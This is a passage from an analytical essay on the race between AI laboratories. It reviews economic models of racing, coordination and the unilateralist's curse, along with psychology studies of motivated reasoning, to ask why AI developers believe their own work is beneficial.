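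Let $V$ be the amount of cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. (A cumulative hazard of $H$ means a catastrophe probability of $1 - e^{-H}$.) A common rule that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff would slow them all down until $V$ has fallen to $r$, the monthly discount rate of 0.25%. A racing laboratory stops slowing much earlier, at

$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $N$ is the number of laboratories, $\kappa$ measures how much each month of head start improves the odds of the prize, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. The first term is $Nr$ instead of $r$ because a laboratory counts only its own share of the hazard it creates. The second term is the value of taking the prize from somebody else, which is worth nothing to the industry as a whole. With $N = 3$, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$, the terms add up to about 8.3% a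 month, or 33 times the figure under a common rule.

In the baseline, racing laboratories put half their compute into capability research and complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they put in 0.06% and take 69 months, and the probability is just under 6%. It falls to 4.1% if the rule also raises every laboratory's safety share to 25%. A common rule that could delay arrival by at most 12 months would leave the probability at 47%. The White House Accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in this model it would not slow the race.

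These figures are assumptions and results derived from them, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research and chose $\kappa$ to produce that share. The speed of the race is therefore an input, and the result is an estimate of how valuable a head start would have to be to explain it. The estimate depends on the assumed danger. In the baseline, the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and a common rule, averaged over the order in which Gan removes the two forces. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that share falls to 44%.

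For some inputs the calibration fails altogether, in that no value of $\kappa$ makes laboratories choose the 50% share. This happens in any of four cases:

- The takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.
- The probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%.
- A 12-month pause for safety work would still leave that probability above about 49%.
- More than about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful models in use, as opposed to making stronger ones.

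The race can continue even if the calibration fails, because when the danger is low, laboratories would go faster than the assumed speed even without a prize. But the 11.8% limit is awkward, because Gan himself cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5 to 10%. He argues that the probability given a full-speed takeoff should be higher than an overall estimate. This is reasonable, but nobody knows how much higher it should be.

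### What one careful laboratory changes

Gan also calculates what happens when one of the three laboratories holds back and the other two respond in their own interest. If none of them holds back, each puts 50% of its compute into capability research and the probability of catastrophe is 75%.

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability, one laboratory restrained | Catastrophe probability, all restrained | Share of the common rule's gain |
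|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One laboratory acting alone achieves a little over a quarter of the reduction that the same rule would achieve if it bound everyone. A fall of 18 percentage points would still be an enormous benefit if the figures were real. Most of the fall comes from the laboratory's own smaller contribution to the danger. If its rivals had carried on at 50%, the model's equations would give a probability of about 61%, so its influence on them accounts for only about 4 points. The laboratory would also finish the takeoff some four years after its rivals, with about a 1% chance of the prize.

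Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful that one firm's caution can influence its rivals. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports the researchers' explanation that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large relative to the rest of what they own, and by speeding up if it is small. His baseline sits exactly on the boundary. Economic theory therefore gives no general answer to whether one firm's caution makes others more cautious.

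Entering the race and then holding back is also different from never entering. Gan's model gives a 53% probability of catastrophe with two racing laboratories, 75% with three, and 81% with four. A third laboratory that races like the others therefore raises the probability by more than 20 percentage points. By the break-even calculation, its safety research and example would have to cut the resulting risk by about 29% just to offset its entry.

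A defender of the frontier argument can reasonably reply that the laboratories in these models are alike. Armstrong et al. give every team the same preferences, and Gan gives every laboratory the same safety share and no way to learn safety methods from another. The models therefore leave out the case of an unusually careful company whose methods spread to its rivals.

Gan's results for better safety research allow a rough test of this reply. Suppose the third laboratory's work made safety research 25% more productive at all three. If the laboratories didn't change speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they respond to the lower danger by racing harder, so it falls only to 66%, still above the 53% with two laboratories and no such improvement. To bring the risk down to 53%, the third laboratory would have to make everyone's safety research between one and a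 half times and twice as productive. That is a large improvement, but a laboratory that found a really good method might conceivably achieve it.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a government-backed project designed to put safety before speed could improve the outcome and lead private competitors to behave more cautiously. This gives the frontier argument some support, because it means an extra developer can help if its priorities really are different. A public project can have such priorities by design, but a private company with shareholders has to keep them while competing for the same prize as everyone else.

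### When restraint is rational

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei said he would prefer that as well. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take this to mean that each firm would rather slow down, but only if its rivals do. In their model, each of two firms advances until it chooses to stop for good, and the risk of disaster lasts only while at least one firm is still advancing.

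If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they stop no later than the point where the risk of going further outweighs the extra profit. The first to stop knows that its rival will notice and will have no reason to go on alone. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning each firm's belief that its rival is rational and not a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, stopping at once and racing until disaster strikes are both equilibria.

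The first premise of the frontier argument, that someone will build powerful AI whatever any one company does, can be partly self-fulfilling. Two firms that would otherwise have stopped can both race because each expects the other to, and each then sees its rival racing, as it predicted.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same economists, models firms that can slow down and later resume, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate $g$, a fraction of the fastest possible rate of development. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. If the hazard from racing is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. If it is above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and racing everywhere is not. Between these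 thresholds, both pacing and racing everywhere are equilibria.

One of their examples falls in this middle range. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. Under the same formulas, two equally advanced firms that both kept to the pace of safety would each get 0.40. Slowing down alone lowers the leader's payoff by only about 1.5%, and joint restraint is worth far more, but a firm that is sure its rival will race still has no reason to slow down.

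Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a company can hide its internal models for some time, it can build a lead before anyone responds, and in the middle range pacing survives only when that delay is short enough. The economists therefore see a use for embedded evaluators who track what a company has built but not released. This is consistent with the finding by Armstrong and his colleagues that information raises the danger, because the two models involve different kinds of information. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose a safety level once. In the economists' model, a firm can see its rival speed up and start racing in response, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from speeding up.

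The two lines of work also differ on how safety research affects speed. In Gan's model, laboratories go faster when safety research is more productive, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier if firms cared at all about the harm to everyone else. If the leaders who signed the extinction statement do care about that harm, their companies should be able to sustain restraint where firms that care only about profit could not.

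*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two states instead of two companies. Most of its authors work at KU Leuven, and two belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. In the model, each state either pauses or races, and a state that races and wins is assumed to have a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. The harm from losing control is $C$, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

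For two equally capable states, a winner who gains everything, and little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas give three cases. If $C$ is below about 1.6, both states race. If it is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each wants to pause as long as the other does, so the obstacle is trust. If it is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. When one state is well ahead, another case is possible, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Amodei fears this outcome with China.

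The model is simple, since each state chooses once and behaves like a single person. It still shows that "they will race, so we must" is not always good reasoning, because a state does better to pause even against a rival that races if losing control would be bad enough.

### Racing without self-deception

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, firms race even though they expect the result to be bad for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. She and her colleagues think this helps explain why some leaders invest billions in AI while warning about it and calling for regulation.

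If these models are right, such conduct is weak evidence of motivated reasoning, because a clear-sighted company would do the same. The developers in them know how dangerous the race is, so the models can't be used to detect self-deception. Roussel and his co-authors treat $C$ as an objective fact and leave mistaken beliefs about it to future work. Fudenberg and Koh describe a firm that wrongly and persistently believes its rival is about to stop, but only to calculate how far two rational firms could go.

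A developer in one of these models could honestly say that it races because the others do, without claiming that its racing makes the world better off. In Gan's model, that second claim would usually be false, because an extra racing laboratory raises the danger.

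## Theories of why builders come to be optimistic

The pressure of a race can keep developers building, but it doesn't explain why they believe their work does good. This belief could become common among builders even if it were false. Everyone may judge honestly, with those who happen to judge most favourably becoming the builders. Or people who have tied their future to the work may find it hard to accept bad news about it.

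### The most optimistic group builds

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several groups, any one of which could alone start a project that affects everyone. Each group wants to go ahead only if the project would be good for the world. None knows the project's true value, so each relies on its own estimate, which is the true value plus a random error.

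Suppose the true value is −1, so the world would be better off without the project, and ten groups estimate it independently with a normal error of standard deviation 1. A group judges the project good if its error is above +1, which has a probability $p$ of about 16%. The chance that at least one of $N$ groups makes this mistake is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

or 82% for ten groups. Those that go ahead put the value at about +0.5 on average. Nobody has reasoned dishonestly, and nobody has anything to gain. The errors of all ten groups average out to roughly zero, but only groups with large positive errors act.

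The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the item's value. Sensible bidders therefore offer less than their estimate. Similarly, a group should start a project only if it estimates the project's value to be well above zero. If the true values of projects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues find that the best threshold is 0.54 for two groups and 1 for four. The same calculation gives about 1.5 for ten. If all ten groups used that threshold, the chance that anyone would start the harmful project would fall from 82% to about 6%, while a project with a true value of +1 would still go ahead more than 97% of the time.

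One of the paper's historical examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and he decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, and this set off Britain's bomb project. Other scientists may have made the same discovery and kept quiet, but their silence made no difference once he had spoken. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to say whether he made a mistake.

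The unilateralist's curse fits the first AI laboratories better than the later ones. It applies when a project has the same value whoever starts it, whereas a company that enters an existing race asks whether its own presence will improve matters. Founders still have to estimate what their own company would add, and those who overestimate it are more likely to found one. The curse also helps explain why someone was likely to build powerful AI whatever any one company did. If enough groups are able to try, one of them will probably go ahead even if most think it a bad idea.

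Real founders' errors are not independent, because founders read the same papers and have often worked together. If all ten groups in the example shared one error, the chance that at least one starts by mistake would be 16% instead of 82%. But if that error were large enough, all ten would go ahead, and their agreement would not be evidence that they were right.

Bostrom and his co-authors concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored the majority, a point that the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but points out that institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug can safely pass it on despite possible side effects,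 because later trials exist to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and names future AI as an example of all three. This seems right, since no later trial would catch an AI catastrophe.

Bostrom and his co-authors also propose a majority vote among everyone able to start the project. But they note that some people may be unable to start it because they thought it harmful and never developed the ability. A vote among today's laboratories would leave out everyone who decided against founding one.

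*Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes a similar point about AI. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In the supplement, they write that some people already worried in 2015 that aligning a superintelligence might be very difficult, and that none of them founded OpenAI. But fear of AI alone did not keep people out. The supplement also quotes a warning about human extinction that Altman wrote shortly before he co-founded the company. If the supplement is right, the founders, unlike those who stayed out, thought they could manage the danger.

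### Hiring, pay and departure

Selection continues after a company is founded. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an internet forum post, observes that the end of the world is financially no worse for a company than bankruptcy. A company that cared only about money would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world to avoid a certain loss of 20% of its market share. The company might do this even though few of its employees would want it to.

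A company's staff can come to be optimistic through hiring. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and nine candidates put it at 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 18%. Their average estimate is correct. If the company ends up with only those who put the risk below 7%, its staff will think on average that it is 4%. They will sincerely support a project that they would reject if they knew the true figure. Recruiters might produce this result by accident if they look for enthusiasm or "culture fit".

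A company can also replace people who object. An employee who expects this may conclude that refusing would achieve nothing, just as a company may conclude that a rival would take its place. The reasoning is incomplete in both cases. According to the post, finding a replacement takes time and the new person will probably be less skilled, so a refusal has some effect. A company might also divide information among teams. If seeing the danger requires three facts and each team knows only one, nobody sees it.

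The post treats pay and the prospect of shaping the future as ways of overcoming reluctance. High pay should also change who stays. A commenter who writes as an OpenAI employee guesses that very capable people who care mainly about money leave after a few years, because they can afford to retire or can found their own company. The remaining senior staff would then be people who enjoy the work or want to be part of something important. They would have less financial reason to believe in the company, but more of their identity would depend on it.

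The author offers these mechanisms as possibilities and does not claim to know which matter most in real laboratories. The same commenter thinks selective hiring is "very real", because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI and others leave under the stress. The commenter doubts that divided information has mattered much so far, and says OpenAI rarely dismisses people for caring about extinction. This is one person's impression of one company, but it suggests that most of the selection happens because people choose to stay away or leave.

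Workers also sort themselves between laboratories. Fortune (2024) described Anthropic as the main beneficiary when safety-minded staff, including the researcher Jan Leike, left OpenAI. Such moves should raise the average level of worry about AI at Anthropic and lower it at OpenAI. But someone who worries about AI and thinks no laboratory can help is unlikely to join Anthropic. Its employees could therefore be both more afraid of AI than most people in the industry and more convinced that their own company improves the world.

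Departures strengthen this pattern if the people who lose confidence are the ones who leave. CNN (2026) reported a possible case in February. Sharma, a safety researcher leaving Anthropic, wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not say this was why he left.

Another commenter on the forum post worries that people at so many AI companies think their own company would use power better than whoever would replace it. They can't all be right if each is comparing itself with the others, though they could be if the likely replacement is an outsider more reckless than any of them. That outsider becomes harder to identify as more companies enter the race.

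### Getting used to the risk

Selection doesn't fully explain how people who think AI might kill everyone can calmly go on building it. *Making Sense of the Death Race* finds "a grain of truth" in the incentive explanation. An engineer may think disaster is likely whatever one person does, and that in the meantime the job brings money and respect. But the paper puts more weight on habit. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%, which is at least ten thousand times higher.

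Conscientious people can get used to avoidable deaths. The supplement recounts that death rates under anaesthesia stayed roughly level for more than two decades, then fell a hundredfold after anaesthetists adopted simple monitoring standards in the 1980s. They had studied safety extensively before then, but their record already looked very good compared with the rest of medicine.

The comparison with bridges is less persuasive, because refusing to build an unsafe bridge removes the danger, while a developer who accepts the frontier argument thinks that refusing would leave the danger in place or make it worse. The figures show how extraordinary the situation is, but someone could accept such a risk without becoming numb to it.

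Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that founders are unusually optimistic, as company founders tend to be, and that some executives accept the arguments about extinction without really feeling them. They present these ideas as guesses. They also need such a theory themselves, because anyone certain that superintelligence would kill everyone has to explain why so many well-informed people are trying to build it.

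*Why Motivated Reasoning?*, another forum post, suggests that people deceive themselves when a short-sighted part of the mind looks for thoughts that a more far-sighted part will accept, as when someone playing a computer game at bedtime finds reasons for one more turn. A commenter adds that people keep pleasant beliefs until something proves them wrong, which rarely happens with a question such as how hard it is to align AI. This is informal speculation, but it would apply especially to beliefs about what would have happened without one's own company.

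### When denial spreads

In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) models mathematically how wishful thinking can take over a whole organisation. He assumes that people enjoy expecting a good future and suffer when they expect a bad one, so a hopeful belief has some value to them even if it is false.

In his model, several people work on a joint project. They all receive the same news about it, which is good with probability $q$ and otherwise bad. Each then decides whether to make an effort ($e_i = 1$), at a cost $c$, or not ($e_i = 0$). Person $i$ eventually receives

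$$U_i = \theta\,\bigl[\alpha e_i + (1-\alpha)\,\bar e_{-i}\bigr]$$

where $\bar e_{-i}$ is the average effort of the others and $1-\alpha$ measures how much each person's result depends on them. The project's value $\theta$ is $\theta_H$ if the news was good and a lower $\theta_L$ if it was bad. While they wait, people also enjoy or suffer $s$ times the payoff they expect. Bénabou sets the costs so that people who accept bad news stop working, while those who remain hopeful carry on.

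After bad news, a person can face it or put it out of mind, perhaps unconsciously. People who know that they tend to forget bad news can't entirely trust their own optimism. For someone who always forgets it, denial only restores the confidence they had before the news arrived. They feel better while they wait, but they also keep working on something they should abandon.

Whether denial spreads depends on what happens when other people carry on after bad news. If the project is still worth something in the bad state ($\theta_L > 0$), their efforts help. The news is then less alarming and easier to face. In a sports team, for example, this kind of optimism is just good morale. If carrying on does harm ($\theta_L < 0$), their efforts make the bad state worse. Anyone who faces the news then has to face the damage that everyone else is about to do as well, so denial becomes more tempting. Bénabou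 calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". For a range of values of $s$, general realism and general denial can both last if

$$(1-q)(\theta_H - \theta_L) < (1-\alpha)(-\theta_L)$$

The right-hand side is the harm that other people's denial does to each person in the bad state. The left-hand side reflects the motive for denial that exists whatever others do. People's choices depend on what others believe only if the harm is large enough compared with this motive.

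For example, let $q = 0.8$, $\theta_H = 1$, $\theta_L = -1$, $\alpha = 0.2$, $c = 0.1$ and $s = 0.25$, and ignore discounting and the mental cost of denial. The condition holds, because 0.4 is less than 0.8. After bad news, the formulas give each person the following payoffs, including the pleasure or dread of waiting:

| | Others face the news | Others ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| The person faces it | 0 | −1.00 |
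| The person ignores it | −0.05 | −0.95 |

Each person does best by copying the others. If everyone ignores the news, they all end up far worse off than if everyone had faced it, but nobody gains by facing it alone. The same people would face the news if each person's result depended only on their own effort ($\alpha = 1$).

A colleague who keeps raising bad news is unwelcome in such a group, especially once the others have done the work and the news can only dampen their hopes. An organisation does better on average if it protects dissenters in advance, even though its members may later want to silence them. Beliefs also spread mainly from managers to staff, because a manager's mistakes hurt the staff much more than the staff's mistakes hurt the manager. Bénabou contrasts this with a 2005 model by Van den Steen in which employees choose managers who already share their views.

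Some of Bénabou's evidence comes from the 2008 housing crash. Managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. People who were only pretending to believe in the market would hardly have put their own money into it. But he acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market.

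### How well an AI race fits

AI laboratories have several features that make denial likely in this model. They work on a new and complex technology that could bring large profits but also disaster. Their employees have shares, specialised skills and reputations that depend on the company. The mechanism might also work between companies. A researcher who concluded that building AI was making the world more dangerous would also have to accept that several rivals would continue anyway, so it would be more comfortable to believe that careful building works.

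But for the leaders who signed the extinction statement, the bad news would have to be that their own company makes the danger worse. In the model, everyone receives this news clearly, so anyone who later disagrees must be in denial. No laboratory has received such clear news, because the evidence about its effect on its rivals is thin and honest people can read it differently.

The payoffs don't match exactly either. In the simple version of the model, everyone shares in a success and a person who stops gets nothing from their own effort. In a race, a company may lose when a rival succeeds, which makes the good outcome less pleasant to look forward to and so weakens the motive for denial. A company that stops may also lose its place to someone else, so it might continue even after facing the facts, as firms do in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors.

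In the model, the prospect of extinction could push people into denial rather than out of it. A worse outcome makes a person's own mistakes more harmful, which favours realism, but it also makes other people's mistakes more frightening. If people's fates are linked closely enough, this fear can outweigh the first effect, and a group that used to be realistic can slip into denial.

Bénabou also expects denial to be more common when people can't easily get out. Anthropic's stock-market listing could test this, because employees who sell their shares have less to lose if the company fails. If he is right, they should become more willing to accept bad news about the company's work. The test is imperfect because those who sell may already have had doubts, and selling shares doesn't reduce anyone's exposure to a global catastrophe.

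### What a belief's origin says about its truth

The genetic fallacy is concluding that a belief is false merely because of how someone came to hold it. *Making Sense of the Death Race* mentions the statistician Ronald Fisher, whose work featured in arguments that smoking might not cause lung cancer because a gene could cause both the smoking and the cancer. Fisher was a smoker, which gave him a motive to doubt the danger, but other scientists still needed evidence about smoking to refute the argument.

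A debunking argument is meant to show that a belief's origin leaves no good reason to trust it, without claiming that the belief is false. It must show that the cause it names produced the belief and would have produced it about as readily if the belief were false. It also fails if the person has good independent reasons for the belief. Someone might join a laboratory out of optimism and later find solid evidence that its work helps. Pointing out that a chief executive owns shares is therefore not enough on its own to debunk their belief that the company's work is beneficial.

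Bayes' rule shows how much such an argument can achieve. Let $B$ mean that a laboratory's work is beneficial and $C$ that the laboratory says so. Then

$$P(B \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid B)\,P(B)}{P(C \mid B)\,P(B) + P(C \mid \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B)}$$

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a laboratory's work is beneficial, and that the laboratory would call it beneficial with probability 0.95 if it is and 0.85 if it isn't. Hearing the laboratory say so raises the listener's probability only to $0.475/(0.475 + 0.425)$, or about 53%, so the claim is weak evidence in the work's favor. Statements against interest deserve more weight. If the laboratory instead admitted that its work did harm, the probability would fall to 25%, because such an admission is three times as likely when the work is harmful.

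Five laboratory employees who independently made the same claim would together raise the probability that it is true from 50% to about 64%. But if the same company hired them for similar views, gave them shares and told them the same things, the last four would add much less evidence than if they were independent.

Selection can weaken testimony in the same way even when everyone is honest. Suppose the project in the ten-group example is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. If a listener picks one group at random and that group judges the project good, the probability that the project is good rises from 50% to 84%. If the listener learns only that at least one of the ten groups judged it good, the probability rises to 55%. If the listener learns that one group judged it good and the other nine judged it bad, the project is almost certainly bad. Nobody knows how many people seriously considered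 founding an AI laboratory and decided that it would do harm.

Explaining the builders' optimism as motivated reasoning weakens only the parts of the frontier argument that rest on their word, such as a company's estimate of how fast AI would have advanced without it. That estimate deserves little weight unless someone without a stake reaches a similar one.

Incentives and selection can shape critics' beliefs too. Yudkowsky and Soares were warning about superintelligence years before ChatGPT, and their standing depends partly on those warnings. Organisations that campaign against AI development attract people who already think it is dangerous. If a critic would condemn a laboratory almost as readily when its work was beneficial as when it was harmful, the condemnation should persuade a listener no more than the laboratory's praise of itself.

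## Studies of how interests shape judgment

Owning part of a company gives a person a reason to think well of it, but people usually can't believe something just because they want it to be true. Kunda (1990) reviewed the early experiments in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* and argued that people reach a conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. To build one, they search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion. Someone who wants to do well at university might recall past successes more readily than failures, and work out a theory of why their personality suits academic life. People who reason this way don't notice that they could have made the opposite case from other things they know.

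On this account, wishes influence judgment most when respectable arguments for the desired conclusion are easy to find. The frontier argument is respectable and depends on a counterfactual that nobody can observe, so a person who hopes it is sound will find it easy to believe. But good arguments would also be easy to find if the conclusion were true.

Kunda also reviewed experiments in which people had a reason to be accurate, such as expecting to justify their judgment to others. These people thought more carefully and showed less of several common biases. But in experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, having to justify a judgment reduced bias only if people knew they would have to do so before they saw the evidence. Wanting to be accurate also helps only people who know a better way to reason about the problem, and there is no agreed method for working out how AI would have developed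 without a particular company.

### Being given a side

Watching people at work can't show whether their interests changed their beliefs, because people choose their jobs. Lawyers tend to be too hopeful about their own cases, but a lawyer may have taken a case because it looked strong. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning people to sides at random, so that any difference between the groups comes from the side they were assigned.

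*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) used a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony and then tried to agree on a settlement, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. They knew that they had identical information and that a judge had already decided the case from the same materials. Before negotiating, each participant guessed the judge's award and said what settlement would be fair.

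Some participants learned their role before they read the testimony and others only afterwards. Among pairs who knew their roles as they read, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of pairs who learned them afterwards. Both groups had the same roles and the same money at stake when they negotiated, but only the first had read the evidence as parties to the dispute.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a later review, attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. It reports that participants who wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating largely lost the bias and reached deadlock much less often. It also describes a field study of pay talks in Pennsylvania, in which teachers' unions and school boards each named neighbouring districts that they considered comparable. The districts the unions named paid more than those the boards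 named, so a union could sincerely say that it was asking only for what similar teachers earned. AI developers have similar freedom in choosing which rival they imagine would take their place.

When Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the lawsuit experiment in a computer laboratory, participants again settled less often if they knew their role first, but the effect was substantially smaller. We can therefore be more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size.

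Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, in *Self-Persuasion* (2022), studied experienced debaters at international competitions, where each team is randomly assigned one side of a motion. The economists asked them about factual claims related to the motion and about the strength of each side's case. Debaters' views shifted towards the side they had to defend, even though they knew it had been assigned at random. The shift persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, and offering ten times as much money for accurate answers did not remove it. The shift was smaller than in laboratory experiments.

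The heads of AI companies spend years making the case for their companies to recruits, investors and officials. If preparing for a single debate can change a person's beliefs a little, years of advocacy might change them more. But the effect may not grow in proportion, because it could wear off between occasions or level off. Company leaders, unlike debaters who are assigned a side, have usually chosen theirs, so any effect of advocacy would add to whatever favorable beliefs led them to choose it.

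### Beliefs that people keep because they seem good

Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that people who favour a belief for moral reasons often know they are doing so and approve of it. This is an exception to Kunda's account, which implies that people would correct a bias if they noticed it.

In the first pair of studies, 347 people considered propositions such as "God exists" and "people have free will". They rated their evidence for each one and said whether believing it would make them more helpful to society or a better friend. When people thought their evidence didn't favour a proposition, they believed it 17% of the time. For the fifth of beliefs with the highest moral ratings, they did so 43% of the time and generally felt justified. Practical advantages, such as an easier life, made no clear difference once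 the researchers accounted for moral value.

The second study tested whether people notice this bias as it happens. The researchers gave 1,070 people a description of one of two real studies of restaurant tipping in Houston, which used very similar methods. One found that white customers left larger tips than non-white customers, and the other found no difference. Half the participants read only about the methods and aims, while the rest also learned the results.

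Participants who learned that the study had found a racial difference rated its quality at 3.49 out of 7, compared with 3.84 among those who knew only its methods. Ratings of the other study hardly changed. The participants who marked down the study with the unwelcome finding also said they were more influenced by their view that judging people's tipping by race is disrespectful (4.24 out of 7, against 3.59). Across all groups, 74% thought this view had influenced them by the right amount.

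In a third study, of 700 people, 70% accepted the finding of no racial difference and 53% accepted the finding of a racial difference. Those who rejected the racial difference attributed as much of this moral bias to themselves as to other participants, although people usually see more bias in others than in themselves.

Many people join Anthropic, a mission-driven company, because they want AI to go well, and for them the belief that their company helps has moral value. It gives purpose to their long hours, and doubting it might feel disloyal to colleagues who are plainly trying to do good. An employee might therefore admit that the mission affects how she reads criticism, and think that it should. Training on cognitive bias would not change her mind, because she already knows about the bias and thinks it is justified.

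Moral concern could also lead a developer to judge her company more harshly. If she thinks helping to cause a catastrophe is worse than missing a chance to prevent one, she may demand unusually strong evidence that her work is safe. Cusimano and Lombrozo examined this kind of reasoning in a fourth study, on medical treatment for adolescents with gender dysphoria, where wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a claim that treatment helps could harm adolescents. Participants recognised that their moral concerns had influenced how they judged new evidence, and they approved of that influence.

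For decisions, it is right to consider the cost of each possible mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that a company's work is harmful, $L_s$ the loss from wrongly stopping and $L_c$ the loss from wrongly continuing. Stopping has the lower expected loss when

$$p > \frac{L_s}{L_s + L_c}$$

If wrongly stopping would be four times as bad as wrongly continuing, the company should continue unless $p$ is above 80%. A developer who thinks harm is 70% likely could therefore continue without bias. The developer would be biased if they then began to treat the 70% as 20% because the lower figure is easier to live with. Exaggerating $L_s$, for example by assuming that the worst possible rival would take over, would also be a bias.

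### Auditors, advisers and drug trials

Professional training might protect people from such influences. Auditors have strict rules about independence, but the companies whose accounts they check usually pay them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five difficult cases to 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. They asked half the auditors to imagine that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half to imagine that they were working for an outside investor.

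Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. Their own valuations were also more favorable to the company, but the difference was not statistically significant. The approval gap is modest, but it appeared in conditions that should have made auditors cautious. The client was imaginary, the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and the participants had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction.

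The other two experiments tested whether people could privately set aside a partisan role. In each experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately estimated the company's value for the experimenters, who told them to be as impartial as possible. The agents earned extra money if their estimate came close to that of a panel of accounting and finance professors, who had valued the company at $14 million.

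In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Some agents received a fixed fee, some had a share in their client's result, and others hoped the client would reward them with future business. These arrangements made no significant difference to the private estimates. Even agents on a fixed fee, who could gain only by being accurate, gave estimates that favoured their client.

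In the second experiment, every agent received a fixed fee, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. Agents knew that their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by about $1.1 million, but their estimates were $2.4 million above the experts'. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.6 million, but they were $2.6 million below. When the researchers offered a bet that an estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts', 57% of agents took it, but only 25% of all estimates were that close.

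These results are evidence against the theory that money alone explains developers' beliefs. A founder who gave away all their shares would still have a team, a public position and years of advocacy, which could bias their judgment. But each experiment had only 56 agents, who stood to gain a few dollars, so Moore and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of money. They also did not test the effect of a stake as large as $17 billion.

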